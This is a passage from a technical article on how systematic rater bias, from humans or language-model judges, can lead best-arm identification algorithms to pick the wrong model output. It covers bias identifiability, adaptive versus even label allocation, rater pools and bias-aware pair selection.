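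Two results offer indirect support. Park and colleagues found that confident wording had its largest effect when the error was a missing step, the type that was hardest to spot. Morabito and colleagues found that expectations changed people's behaviour most when the task was making up funny acronyms, which had no correct answer. That task always came last, however, so the effect may have grown with time instead. Both results suggest that surface cues matter more when quality is hard to judge, which isn't the same as two answers being close in quality. For example, most raters would struggle to tell a valid long proof from an invalid one, even though the difference in quality is large.

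A proper test would estimate the effect of a surface feature separately for pairs with small and large differences in independently measured quality. Sharma and colleagues' regression instead gives each feature a single effect on the log-odds of being preferred, regardless of how else the answers differ.

Even a constant effect of that kind changes win rates more for close pairs. If a surface feature adds 0.25 to the log-odds, it raises a win rate of 50% to 56%, but one of 90% only to 92% and one of 99% to 99.2%. The increase from 50% to 56% is about the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature. If the worse answer has that advantage, raters choose it more often than the better one whenever the better one's unbiased win rate is below about 56%.

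## Why does systematic bias break the guarantee?

Every guarantee so far relies on all the confidence intervals containing the true means with probability at least 1 − δ. This still holds when raters are biased, but the means are then those of the biased ratings, so what an algorithm has shown when it stops applies to those ratings and not necessarily to the quality of the outputs.

### What the intervals contain

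An algorithm such as LUCB stops when the bottom of one answer's interval, L, lies above the top of every other answer's interval, U. If the intervals are correct, the mean μᵢ of the returned answer and the mean μⱼ of any other answer satisfy

μᵢ ≥ Lᵢ > Uⱼ ≥ μⱼ.

Since the labels carry the raters' biases, μᵢ and μⱼ are observed means, and the inequalities show that

qᵢ + bᵢ > qⱼ + bⱼ,

which is not the same as qᵢ > qⱼ. To get from one to the other, one has to know something about the biases.

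In their work on language-model judges, Ao and colleagues construct one confidence sequence for the mean of the judge's scores, which is valid however biased the judge is. They need a second one for the average difference between the judge's scores and the human audits.

In the running example, B's labels average 0.73 although its target quality is 0.68. With the one-look Hoeffding widths used earlier, B's interval has a nominal error rate of 1.25% at every sample size. After 100 labels, its half-width is about 0.16 and it almost always contains both numbers. After about 1,000 labels, the half-width is 0.05 and the interval misses 0.68 half the time. After about 4,000, it nearly always misses 0.68.

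The algorithm returns the answer with the highest observed mean with probability at least 1 − δ. If rater bias gives B the highest observed mean, the algorithm makes the wrong choice at least 95% of the time at δ = 0.05. A more cautious user who sets δ to 0.01 gets the wrong answer at least 99% of the time.

### How much bias is enough?

Let i be the best answer and j a rival. The rival has the higher observed mean when qⱼ + bⱼ > qᵢ + bᵢ, which rearranges to

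bⱼ − bᵢ > qᵢ − qⱼ = Δⱼ.

The wrong answer wins when the differential bias in its favour exceeds its gap. B wins whether raters overrate it by 0.03 or underrate A by 0.03 because A sounds hesitant. To overtake A, B needs a differential bias above 0.02, C above 0.10 and D above 0.30. A bias as large as the 24-point effect of persuasive arguments in Wen and colleagues' experiment would put C well ahead of A, at 0.84 against 0.70, but would leave D behind at 0.64.

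The same condition limits the loss, because a wrong winner's gap is always smaller than the differential bias that put it first. A differential bias of 0.05 can therefore lower target quality by at most 0.05. If B wins, the user loses only 0.02, which a team with a tolerance of 0.03 would have accepted anyway. Small biases mostly swap near-ties, so it takes a large one, such as a bias toward persuasive wrong answers, to put a bad answer first.

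In pairwise comparisons, the answer chosen more than half the time wins. If unbiased raters would choose A over B 55% of the time, a bias that moves six votes in every hundred from A to B makes B the winner. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved, for a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model, that a ranking that ignores bias puts the worse answer first whenever the bias in its favour exceeds the difference in quality, however many comparisons are collected.

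The researchers also demonstrated this effect with language models as judges. They assembled pools of 30 answers to a factual question from true and false statements, so that exactly five answers in each pool were fully correct. They then added empty, authoritative-sounding phrases to some answers, regardless of quality. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, judged all 870 ordered pairs in each pool. On average, only half of its five top-ranked answers were among the five correct ones, and the result did not improve with more comparisons. Stronger judges such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all five. Because the judges were models, the size of the effect doesn't carry over to people. But the researchers knew the true quality of every answer because they had assembled the answers themselves, and such knowledge is rare in studies of human raters.

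### Three biases for answer B

Suppose a team collects the same number of labels on A and B, picks the answer with the higher average, and tosses a coin if they tie. The table shows how often the team picks B.

| Bias on B | Observed mean of B | 100 labels each | 1,000 labels each | 10,000 labels each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 38% | 17% | 0.1% |
| +0.01 | 0.69 | 44% | 31% | 6% |
| +0.02 | 0.70 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
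| +0.05 | 0.73 | 68% | 93% | nearly 100% |

A bias of 0.01 leaves A in front but halves the observed gap. The team would see only that the two answers were very close, and would need about four times as many labels to separate them. On the one-look calculation, the total for all four answers rises from 52,000 labels to about 204,000, and the cost from $19,000 to $73,000. A better algorithm can't avoid this increase, because Garivier and Kaufmann's lower bound also rises, from 11,500 labels to about 45,000.

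Bias can also reduce the number of labels needed. If raters underrated B by 0.01 instead, the observed gap would be 0.03, and choosing between the outputs would take fewer than half as many labels as without bias. A quick decision is therefore not evidence of a large difference in quality.

**A bias of 0.02** makes A and B tie exactly at 0.70. An elimination rule or LUCB without a tolerance can stop only when one interval lies entirely above the other, which is impossible while both contain 0.70. With probability at least 0.95, both intervals always contain 0.70, and the algorithm requests labels for A and B forever. In the remaining runs it may stop, and it is as likely to return B as A. Ao and colleagues assume a unique best arm for this reason when they prove that their algorithm eventually stops. With a fixed budget of any size, the algorithm is equally likely to choose A or B.

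Exact ties are unlikely in practice, but near-ties are almost as bad. A bias of 0.019 can shrink a gap of 0.02 to an observed gap of 0.001, which takes 400 times as many labels to detect. As with exact ties, a tolerance lets the algorithm stop.

**A bias of 0.05** reverses the order, so collecting more labels makes the result worse. The chance of picking A falls from 32% with 100 labels each to 7% with 1,000, and approaches zero as more are added. A coin toss would pick A 50% of the time without any labels. The observed gap of 0.03 is also wider than the real one, so a fixed-confidence algorithm reaches the wrong answer sooner than it would have reached the right one without the bias.

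### Why careless raters do less harm

Careless raters make many mistakes, but those mistakes need not favour either answer. Suppose that a rater's choice between two answers flips at random with probability ε, whichever answer the rater preferred. If the first answer would win with probability p, it now wins with probability

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p),

and therefore

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

The margin is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so the better answer still wins with enough comparisons as long as ε is below one half. With ε = 0.2, the multiplier is 0.6, and a win rate of 55% becomes 53%. Near a tie, the team then needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many comparisons, so 400 become about 1,100.

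*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models carelessness in two ways. In the first, an annotator sometimes answers at random and otherwise judges properly. Random answers are right half the time, so a flip rate of 0.2 corresponds to guessing on 40% of the pairs. In the second, lower commitment multiplies the difference between the two Bradley–Terry scores by a smaller number. Both pull the win rate towards 50% without reversing it.

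At a flip rate of one half, the labels contain no information, and above that they favor the worse output more often than the better one. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) finds the same symmetry for models trained on flipped preferences. The expected error at a flip rate of ε is one minus the expected error at 1 − ε, so it is one half when ε is one half.

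Experiments on training also suggest that random errors mainly increase the amount of data needed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 preference labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. Performance followed the same trend as without noise, with a slightly looser fit. The proposed explanation is that averaging out the noise takes more samples. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated random flip rates of up to 40%. With normally distributed features, such flips don't bias the direction of the preference that DPO learns, so noise-resistant methods can improve only its scale and calibration.

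All of this depends on the flips being unrelated to the answers. Suppose 55% of raters would prefer A to B on careful reading. Those who prefer A choose B by mistake 20% of the time, because B looks more thorough, while those who prefer B choose A by mistake only 5% of the time. A's share of the votes then falls to 46%, so the raters pick the wrong winner, even though they make mistakes on only 13% of their comparisons, compared with 20% for the careless raters above.

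Carelessness can become a bias when raters score answers one at a time. If they skim A because it is long and flip 20% of their verdicts on it, its approval rate falls from 0.70 to 0.62. If they read B properly and flip only 5% of their verdicts, its approval rate falls from 0.68 to about 0.66. B now leads, although no rater prefers short answers.

### Why the labels can't show that something is wrong

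It would be less of a problem if biased labels looked different from unbiased ones. But the observed means of 0.70 for A and 0.73 for B have at least two explanations:

- A has a target quality of 0.70 and B of 0.68, and raters overrate B by 0.05.
- A has a target quality of 0.70 and B of 0.73, and raters are unbiased.

The approval rate fully determines the distribution of independent yes/no labels. The labels therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, and any algorithm returns each answer with the same probability in both. An algorithm that meets the fixed-confidence requirement for unbiased labels must return B at least 95% of the time in the second world, so it also returns B at least 95% of the time in the first, where B is the wrong answer.

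High agreement among raters doesn't rule out a shared bias, but a second group of raters can sometimes reveal one. If crowdworkers prefer B and pharmacists prefer A, at least one group's average differs from the target. To conclude that the crowdworkers are wrong, the team needs a reason beyond the labels to trust the pharmacists more.

Pairwise comparisons have the same problem. If each answer has a bias bᵢ on the scale of the Bradley–Terry scores, then

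pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(θᵢ + bᵢ) − (θⱼ + bⱼ)])),

where θᵢ now stands for quality alone. Only the sums θᵢ + bᵢ affect the votes, so one can move any amount from bias to quality without changing a single win probability. Since each answer can have its own bias, the model can fit the votes perfectly and still rank the answers wrongly.

Xu and colleagues proved that adding a term for a likely cause of the bias, such as length, does not correct for it when every answer has its own unknown quality. Suppose each answer's score is its quality θᵢ plus c·xᵢ, where xᵢ describes the answer's length or elaboration and c is estimated along with the qualities. For any number d, replacing θᵢ with θᵢ + d·xᵢ and c with c − d leaves every win probability unchanged. In 48 pools of votes by language-model judges, they found that changing c and refitting the qualities made no difference to how well the model explained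 the votes, whether a pool had 240 comparisons or 6,320.

Statistical software will still report a "length-corrected" score, because it assumes that quality is unrelated to length. In the pools with five correct answers, that assumption was true by design, and the correction raised the share of correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B found from 0.50 to 0.82. On a set of machine-written summaries where the longer ones tended to be better, the same kind of correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 0.52 to 0.43. The researchers couldn't tell from the votes alone whether the assumption held.

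Showing raters each pair of answers in both orders reveals position bias but not length bias, because swapping the order doesn't change an answer's length. Comparing a short and a long version of the same content can test for length bias.

### The theorem of Ao and colleagues

The first part of Theorem 1 in Ao and colleagues' work generalizes this argument to any algorithm that sees only the scores of a possibly biased judge and never requests a human audit. For every such algorithm, there are two problems that produce the same distribution of observations but have different best arms. In at least one of them, the algorithm picks the wrong arm with probability at least ½, however many scores it collects.

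The proof needs only two arms. The judge gives each arm a score of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the audited outcome depends on the score as follows:

| Arm in the first world | Outcome if the score is 0 | Outcome if the score is 1 | True mean | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Arm 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Suppose that in one world arm 1 is better than arm 2 by 0.2, but the judge underrates arm 1 by 0.1 and overrates arm 2 by 0.1, so the differential bias equals the gap. In a second world, the arms swap both their true values and their biases, so arm 2 is better. The scores are fair coin flips for both arms in both worlds.

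Suppose the algorithm returns arm 1 with probability r. The scores have the same distribution in both worlds, so r is the same in both. The algorithm is wrong with probability 1 − r in the first world and r in the second, and the larger of these is at least ½. This holds even if the algorithm chooses arms adaptively or stops at a random time, because after any given history, its next choice and the resulting score have the same distribution in both worlds.

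Tossing a coin achieves the bound of ½ exactly. An algorithm that relies on the scores can do much worse when they favour the wrong arm, as in the case of B. In the March 2026 version of their work, Ao and colleagues report a four-arm simulation in which a procedure without audits picked the right arm 0% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

Yang and colleagues used a similar pair of worlds for their result on labels from an earlier project. More of the old labels would not help there either, because the limit holds even when their means are known exactly.

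Ao and colleagues state their theorem for an automatic judge and treat the human audit as the truth, but the proof also holds if human labels replace the judge's scores. It assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1, that the algorithm sees nothing else relevant to quality, and that biases may differ between arms. The target can then be whatever the labels should measure, such as whether a program passes a full set of tests. With yes/no labels, raters would approve each answer half the time in both worlds.

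The theorem assumes that the bias could be large enough to produce both worlds. If a team knew that its raters never misjudge an answer by more than 0.05, it could rule out both rows of the table, and some guarantees survive under such a bound. But a differential bias of 0.2 is plausible for human raters, since Wen and colleagues found a larger effect in their experiment.

### Aren't raters right most of the time?

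Raters may well be accurate on average, but that doesn't ensure a correct choice between two particular answers. In the running example, the bias of 0.05 could come from raters who wrongly approve of B in one out of every twenty labels it receives and make no other mistakes. If all four answers had equally many labels, 98.75% of the labels would be correct. With enough labels, the algorithm would still choose B almost every time, whereas raters who flip 20% of pairwise choices at random would eventually lead it to A.

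Altschuler and colleagues show how a minority of bad samples can make it impossible to pin down the centre of an arm's true values. Suppose the true values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, but 10% of the samples come from another source. If those samples fall just outside the true range, on both sides, the combined data can be spread evenly between −1.11 and 1.11. The same data could then come from true values centred anywhere between −0.11 and 0.11, and even infinitely many samples would not narrow this range.

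A judge can be excellent at recognising good outcomes and still be useless for choosing between arms. In Ao and colleagues' proof, a score of 1 always means a better outcome than a score of 0 from the same arm, and the correlation between score and outcome across both arms is 0.97. The judge would look reliable if checked on a mixed sample, but its scores give no information about which arm is better.

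The objection is correct only if more than half of the rater pool prefers the better answer in the pair that decides the contest, because more independent votes then lead to the right choice. But overall accuracy is an average over many pairs, most of them easier. In Xu and colleagues' test of GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, the judge agreed with human-verified preferences on 94% of ordinary pairs, but on 58% of pairs in one set where the worse answer looked attractive. It chose the longer answer in 40% of the pairs in that set, although the longer answer was better in only 13%.

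The average is even less reassuring when the pool of candidates is large. Suppose one weak answer in a hundred is persuasive enough for most raters to prefer it to the best answer. With three weak answers, the chance that the pool contains at least one like this is about 3%. With 99 weak answers, it is about 63%, even though most raters would still correctly judge 99% of the comparisons with the best answer.

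## Does adaptive allocation make the damage worse than an even split?

If the pool of outputs is fixed and each output's bias stays constant, an even split eventually picks the same wrong winner as adaptive allocation, because the number of labels an output gets doesn't change the average they approach. When raters overrate B by 0.05, B's average approaches 0.73 and A's approaches 0.70 under any allocation that keeps labelling both.

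Adaptive allocation mainly reaches the wrong answer, B, faster than an even split does. With a budget of 10,000 labels for the four answers, an even split picks B about 99.1% of the time, and sequential halving with pooled labels picks it about 99.8% of the time. The even split picks B slightly less often only because its averages are noisier, which would be a drawback with unbiased raters.

### Close calls and early stops

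Adaptive algorithms put most of their labels on outputs so close that a small differential bias can change the winner. With B overrated, successive elimination gives 97% of its labels to A and B, while an even split gives them half. Both methods still choose between the same two averages, so concentrating labels on them doesn't make the choice more vulnerable to bias. It gives a more precise estimate of a difference that the bias has shifted by 0.05.

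The bias also ends the search sooner. The smallest observed gap rises from 0.02 to 0.03, so the complexity sum H falls from about 5,111 to about 2,291, and the algorithm certifies the wrong answer with under half as many labels. This effect comes from the stopping rule, so it also occurs with an even split. For even sampling, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Best of both worlds*, measure complexity as the number of arms divided by the square of the smallest gap. That measure falls by nearly the same proportion, from 10,000 to about 4,400.

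Bias can also favour the answer that really is best, and then it speeds up a correct decision. The label counts below use the one-look Hoeffding intervals from earlier:

| Raters | H | Labels with elimination | Labels with an even split | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 5,111 | 52,000 | 101,500 | A |
| Overrate B by 0.05 | 2,291 | 23,000 | 45,000 | B |
| Overrate A by 0.05 | 461 | 4,700 | 8,300 | A |

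At 36 cents per label, elimination costs about $8,400 and an even split costs about $16,000, but both give the wrong answer.

Eliminating answers with fewer labels can indirectly increase overrating, because it makes larger pools practical, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a badly overrated answer. The winner from a larger pool may still be a better answer. Suppose quality and bias vary independently between answers, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. With plenty of labels, the winner among four answers is on average 0.036 better than a typical answer, and raters overrate it by 0.036. Among 100 answers, both figures rise to 0.089, so the larger pool yields a better answer with a more inflated rating. Rare but very large biases, such as those towards persuasive wrong answers, could instead make the larger pool's winner worse.

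### Labels that might have revealed a pattern

An even split gives C and D thousands of labels. Those labels don't affect the winner, but they could show that ratings rise with length, which might make a team suspicious of B.

Losing this evidence matters less than it first appears, because we can't tell from the votes alone whether longer answers are overrated or really better. The proof by Xu and colleagues applies here too.

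Comparing a short and a long version of the same content can settle the question if the extra words add nothing of value. Xu and colleagues tested this with four language models as judges. When they treated both versions as equal in quality, the evidence about the size of the length effect rose from 10.8 units of log-likelihood with 8 pairs of versions to 172.7 with 40.

Adaptive allocation can leave such a test with too few labels. If the pool contained two versions of D, elimination would drop both after roughly 100 labels each. The standard error of their difference would be about 0.07, too large to detect a length effect of 0.05. An even split would collect about 11,000 labels on each version, far more than necessary. Around 800 each would put an effect of 0.05 at two standard errors, so reserving labels for the test would use fewer labels than giving up adaptive allocation.

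### Biases that change during the work

An even split has an advantage when rating standards shift over time. Suppose the morning's raters overrate every answer by 0.05 and the afternoon's raters underrate every answer by 0.05. Neither group favours A or B. But if an adaptive algorithm collects 1,000 labels on A in the morning and 3,000 in the afternoon, and 2,000 on B in each session, A's average tends towards 0.675 and B's towards 0.68. B wins because the uneven timing has turned a shared bias into a bias against A. Collecting as many labels on A as on B in each session would have preserved A's lead of 0.02.

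Uneven text difficulty caused the same kind of problem in the translation experiment of Zouhar and colleagues. Qin and Russo (2022) study it more generally in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*. They simulated a week-long product test with 100 users a day, whose responses depended on the day of the week. Both even sampling and an elimination rule ended the week with a nearly optimal option. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best given the data so far, did poorly because it ignored the day.

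Their remedy, *deconfounded Thompson sampling*, records the context of each observation and estimates how each option would perform across the usual mix of contexts. It then samples each option with a probability equal to the estimated chance that the option has the best overall average. This method also led to a nearly optimal choice. For human labels, the context could be the rater group or the shift. Recording the context doesn't help against a bias that favours B in every group.

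Successive elimination is partly protected because it collects one label on every surviving answer in each round. If a round finishes before the raters change, A and B have the same mix of morning and afternoon labels. LUCB and Track-and-Stop don't guarantee this balance.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved that if the shifts can follow any pattern, sampling arms uniformly at random achieves the best possible rate of error in the worst case. When an arm starts badly and catches up later, its place in the final ranking can depend on exactly how badly it started, and an adaptive algorithm may have taken too few early samples to estimate that. They also proved that no algorithm can be optimal both in this worst case and on every problem with ordinary noise. They define the best arm as the one with the highest total reward, including any distortion, so their results offer no protection against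 a constant rater bias.

Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2020), in *Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking*, do measure success by the undistorted means. They let an adversary shift the rewards and write C for the sum, over all T samples, of the largest shift on any arm at that moment. Their algorithm resembles sequential halving, but picks at random among the survivors instead of following a fixed schedule. With high probability, the mean of the arm it returns falls short of the best by at most

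8 · (C/T) · (number of rounds).

An even random split has one round, so its limit is 8C/T. Halving takes two rounds with four answers, which raises the limit to 16C/T, and four rounds with 16 answers, which raises it to 32C/T. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that halving loses more. In return, halving has a better bound on the probability of exceeding its limit.

Zhong and colleagues also showed that their randomised version of halving tolerates more corruption than the fixed-schedule version, by a factor equal to the number of arms. Even though raters are not adversaries, a fixed rotation can line up with their shifts, and randomising the order requires no extra ratings.

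### Choosing which pairs to compare

When a model learns from comparisons between many pairs, the choice of pairs can change the overall bias even if the bias on each pair is constant. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect for language models used in place of human raters.

For each pair z, let δ(z) be the judge's probability of preferring the first answer minus the human probability, and let X(z) be the difference between the two answers' features. The average of δ(z)X(z) determines how the judge's errors push the learned reward. If ν is the reference distribution of pairs, ξ the distribution after selection, and ω(z) the factor by which selection makes pair z more or less common, then

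b_ξ = b_ν + E_ν[(ω(z) − 1) · δ(z) · X(z)].

Biases that cancel under the reference distribution, so that b_ν is zero, need not cancel after selection. Suppose the only feature is length, and the first answer in each pair is one unit longer. In half of the pairs, the judge chooses the longer answer 10 percentage points too often, and in the other half 10 points too rarely. The average error is zero. If an algorithm takes 80% of its pairs from the first half, the average becomes

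0.8 · 0.10 − 0.2 · 0.10 = 0.06.

If people are indifferent to length, a reward model trained on the selected pairs would predict that they choose the longer answer 56% of the time. A different selection could just as well reduce an existing bias. Selection does not affect a decision based on a single pair's win rate, because that rate stays the same however often raters see the pair.

The method of Du and colleagues, *nuisance-adjusted optimal design* (NAOD), takes the judge's bias into account when choosing pairs. A "nuisance" is a quantity that one has to estimate to get at another. The steps are:

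1. Use earlier pairs that have both human and judge labels to learn which features go with disagreement between them.
2. Calculate how much each candidate pair would reveal about human preferences once the judge's bias also has to be estimated.
3. Give more weight to the preferences that most affect the final model's choices.
4. Select the whole set of pairs before seeing any of their labels.
5. Fit human preferences and the judge's bias together, using the new judge labels and some human labels.

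With a single feature, the information left in step 2 is A − C²/D, where A is the apparent information about human preferences, D is the information about the bias, and C is the overlap between them. If A and D are both 1 and C is 0.8, 0.36 remains. With complete overlap, the judge's labels add no information about human preferences. In step 4, the *Frank–Wolfe algorithm* gradually shifts weight towards the most useful candidates. The method then rounds the weights to a set of whole pairs.

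Du and colleagues tested NAOD on 49,635 stored comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They used 17 language-model judges, 15 random splits of the data and 15 budget combinations, with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Regret measures how far the trained model's choices are from those of a reference model fitted to separate human votes.

| Selection rule | Mean regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
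|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| New human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Random pairs | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most uncertain pairs | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Matched design without bias adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD's mean regret was 29.1% lower than that of the matched design, which differed only in ignoring the judge's bias when it selected pairs. Both designs used the same final model, which corrected for that bias. NAOD predicted human choices only 0.06 percentage points better.

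Choosing the most uncertain pairs gave much worse results than choosing random ones, but judge bias may not be the main reason, because using only new human labels, which contain no judge bias, gave even worse results. With so few labels, an unbalanced or noisy sample can make the fitted model worse than the starting model.

NAOD's advantage over the matched design also shrank as the number of judge labels grew, and it depends on having enough earlier data. In a simulation, the matched design did better when there were only a quarter as many earlier observations as new judge labels, and NAOD did better once there were twice as many. The Chatbot Arena test used 8,575 earlier comparisons to learn the features.

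In all these tests, the biased labellers were models, and human votes served as the truth. The identity also applies to crowdworkers judged against experts, but the 29.1% figure doesn't.

### A different bias that fades with more labels

Statisticians also use "bias" for an error that adaptive sampling creates even when every rater is fair. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that if an algorithm favours arms that look good, each arm's average at a fixed time is too low in expectation. This happens because an arm with a lucky start gets more samples, which pull its average back towards the truth, while an arm with an unlucky start gets few, so its average stays low.

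In their smallest example, an algorithm samples arms A and B once each, then gives a third sample to whichever scored higher, with ties going to A. With unbiased raters, this underestimates A by 0.071 and B by 0.033 on average.

The title of that work is too general, as Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) showed in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* Stopping when the results look good and reporting the arm that looks best both push the average up. A team that stopped at A's first approval would, in expectation, report an average of 0.83 instead of 0.70. For lil'UCB, a best-arm algorithm based on upper confidence bounds, Shin et al. proved that the upward effects outweigh the downward ones, so the average of the arm it returns is always too high in expectation.

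These errors are small in a long search. If two answers both have an approval rate of 0.70, the higher of their averages overstates that rate by about 0.026 after 100 labels each and by 0.0016 after 25,000. Confidence sequences already allow for these errors, so the best-arm guarantees still hold. Collecting more labels does not reduce a rater bias of 0.05.

This bias fades only for answers that keep getting labels. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) proves that the chosen arm's average converges to its true mean if its number of samples grows without limit. It also gives an example in which an algorithm may abandon an arm for good after one extreme result, and that arm's average never converges to its true mean. An answer that elimination drops early can likewise keep an average that is too low, so a team that wants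 to know how good C was should collect fresh labels on it.

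## What can be guaranteed without any trusted labels?

A team that has only ordinary labels can't find out how biased those labels are. It can still reduce the bias by changing what raters see and who the raters are. If it has a credible limit on the remaining bias, it can also rule out some answers with a stated confidence, though often more than one answer will remain.

### Removing causes of bias in advance

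Randomizing the order of the answers is the simplest measure against position bias. Suppose raters choose whichever answer comes first four percentage points too often. If the order is randomized independently in each of 100 comparisons, this bias typically shifts A's win rate by only 0.004, which is small compared with the sampling error of 0.05. Showing each order exactly 50 times removes the shift.

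Hiding information works for biases that come from outside the text, such as the name of the model or the votes of earlier raters. Length and format are harder to hide because they are part of the answer. A team can strip out headings and bold type, or have a language model rewrite all the answers to the same length. But raters then judge a text that no user will see, and rewriting can add or remove mistakes. If brevity is part of the quality being measured, matching lengths also removes a real difference between the answers. Asking for the same length and format when the model first writes the candidates is cleaner.

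These measures remove only the causes of bias that someone has identified. If B's bias of 0.05 comes entirely from its length, matching lengths lowers its observed mean to 0.68, and A wins. If half of the bias comes from B's confident tone, matching lengths lowers the mean only to 0.705, and B still beats A. Formatting rules also don't remove persuasive false arguments.

### What more raters can average out

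Suppose that A and B are two systems instead of two answers, with true approval rates of 0.70 and 0.68 over many prompts. Each of R raters judges both systems' answers to m prompts. Because every rater judges both systems, a rater who is equally lenient towards both has no effect on the difference. What remains is each rater's differential bias, which has a part that all raters share and a personal part. If σ_b is the standard deviation of the personal part across raters and σ is the noise in one judgment of the difference, the variance of the estimated difference is

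σ_b²/R + σ²/(Rm).

More judgments from the same raters shrink only the noise term. With approval rates near 0.70, σ is about 0.65. For σ_b = 0.10, the standard errors are:

| Raters | Prompts per rater | Judgments in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 10 | 250 | 0.046 |
| 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 0.024 |
| 25 | No limit | No limit | 0.020 |
| 250 | 10 | 2,500 | 0.015 |
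| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.013 |

With 25 raters, a standard error of 0.02 remains no matter how many labels each rater gives. That is as large as the gap between A and B, so the worse system has a 16% chance of coming out ahead. Halving the standard error requires 100 raters.

If the 25 raters each judged 400 prompts, a best-arm algorithm that treats all the labels as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.0065 when the real one is 0.021. Its confidence intervals would be about a third as wide as they should be. Using a new rater for every label, or counting each rater's average as a single observation, would fix this.

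Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found the same effect in real ratings. They resampled existing datasets to see how many ratings it takes to tell a model that matches human judgments from a slightly worse one. In one dataset, of social media comments rated for toxicity, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the resampling ignored these batches, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect a difference in accuracy, but keeping each batch together raised the number to 2,500.

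The shared part of the bias doesn't appear in the formula, because it doesn't vary between raters. If raters overrate B by 0.05 on average, the estimate is off by 0.05 whether there are 25 raters or 25,000. Recruiting from several pools can help if their biases run in opposite directions. For example, mixing equal numbers from a pool that overrates B by 0.05 and one that underrates it by 0.03 leaves a bias of 0.01. Without trusted labels, though, nobody knows whether the pools' biases are opposite.

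### More items or more raters per item?

When the arms are systems, a team must also decide whether to have a few people rate many items or many people rate a few. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026), a study from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, used a simulator to examine this choice. For each item, the simulator draws the probabilities of the possible labels from a distribution fitted to a real dataset. Human raters and model A both label the item with those probabilities, while model B's probabilities are 30% noise in the runs shown below. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of ratings at which a significance test could tell A from B.

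The experiments used budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 500 raters per item. The table compares two of the four measures. Accuracy is how often a model's most common label matches the raters'. Total variation is the distance between the model's whole distribution of labels and the raters'.

| Dataset | Ratings needed, accuracy | Raters per item | Ratings needed, total variation | Raters per item |
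|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google, Korn and Welty (2026) stress that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and that more than ten are often necessary. The table shows that the number needed depends on the measure. Many raters per item help with measuring how opinions are distributed, but for majority labels it is usually better to rate more items.

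Choosing the system with the highest average score is closer to the second case. Variance between items adds error to the average that shrinks only with more items, just as the error from variance between raters shrinks only with more raters, so each new label should ideally come from a new rater on a new item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. When the arms are answers to a single prompt, there are no other items, so the choice between rating new items and rating the same ones again doesn't arise.

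The researchers did not test their recommendations on newly collected ratings because doing so would have exceeded their budget. Their simulator also can't represent rater bias, since it defines the best model as the one that labels items exactly as the raters do. The study is about making results repeatable, and even a perfectly repeatable result can be biased.

### Choosing which rater to ask

Raters also differ in skill and price. Freedman and colleagues model a rater's skill with a number β ≥ 0, which multiplies the difference between two options' values in the Bradley–Terry formula. A rater with β = 0 guesses, and a rater with a very high β almost always picks the better option. If a rater with β = 1 prefers the better of two close answers 55% of the time, one with β = 2 does so about 60% of the time. By the rule of two standard errors, the second rater needs about 100 comparisons to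 tell the answers apart, while the first needs about 400. For close calls, it is therefore worth paying up to four times as much per comparison for a rater with twice the β.

Their algorithm, active teacher selection, plans several steps ahead. At each step it chooses whether to act on what it has learned or request another comparison, and which rater to ask. They tested it on a simulated system that recommends conferences to a student and can consult professors whose judgment ranges from random to excellent. The algorithm did better than methods that began by asking questions for a fixed period, and choosing a specific professor worked better than leaving the choice open.

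This reduces noise, but it can't correct a shared bias. Since β is never negative, the model assumes that every rater favours the better option or is indifferent. A rater who reliably prefers the longer answer would look highly skilled. Selecting raters by their agreement with each other can strengthen a bias. If 60% of a pool prefers B for its length and 40% checks the facts and prefers A, keeping only those who agree with the majority raises B's share of the vote from 60% to 100%.

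### Assuming a limit on the bias

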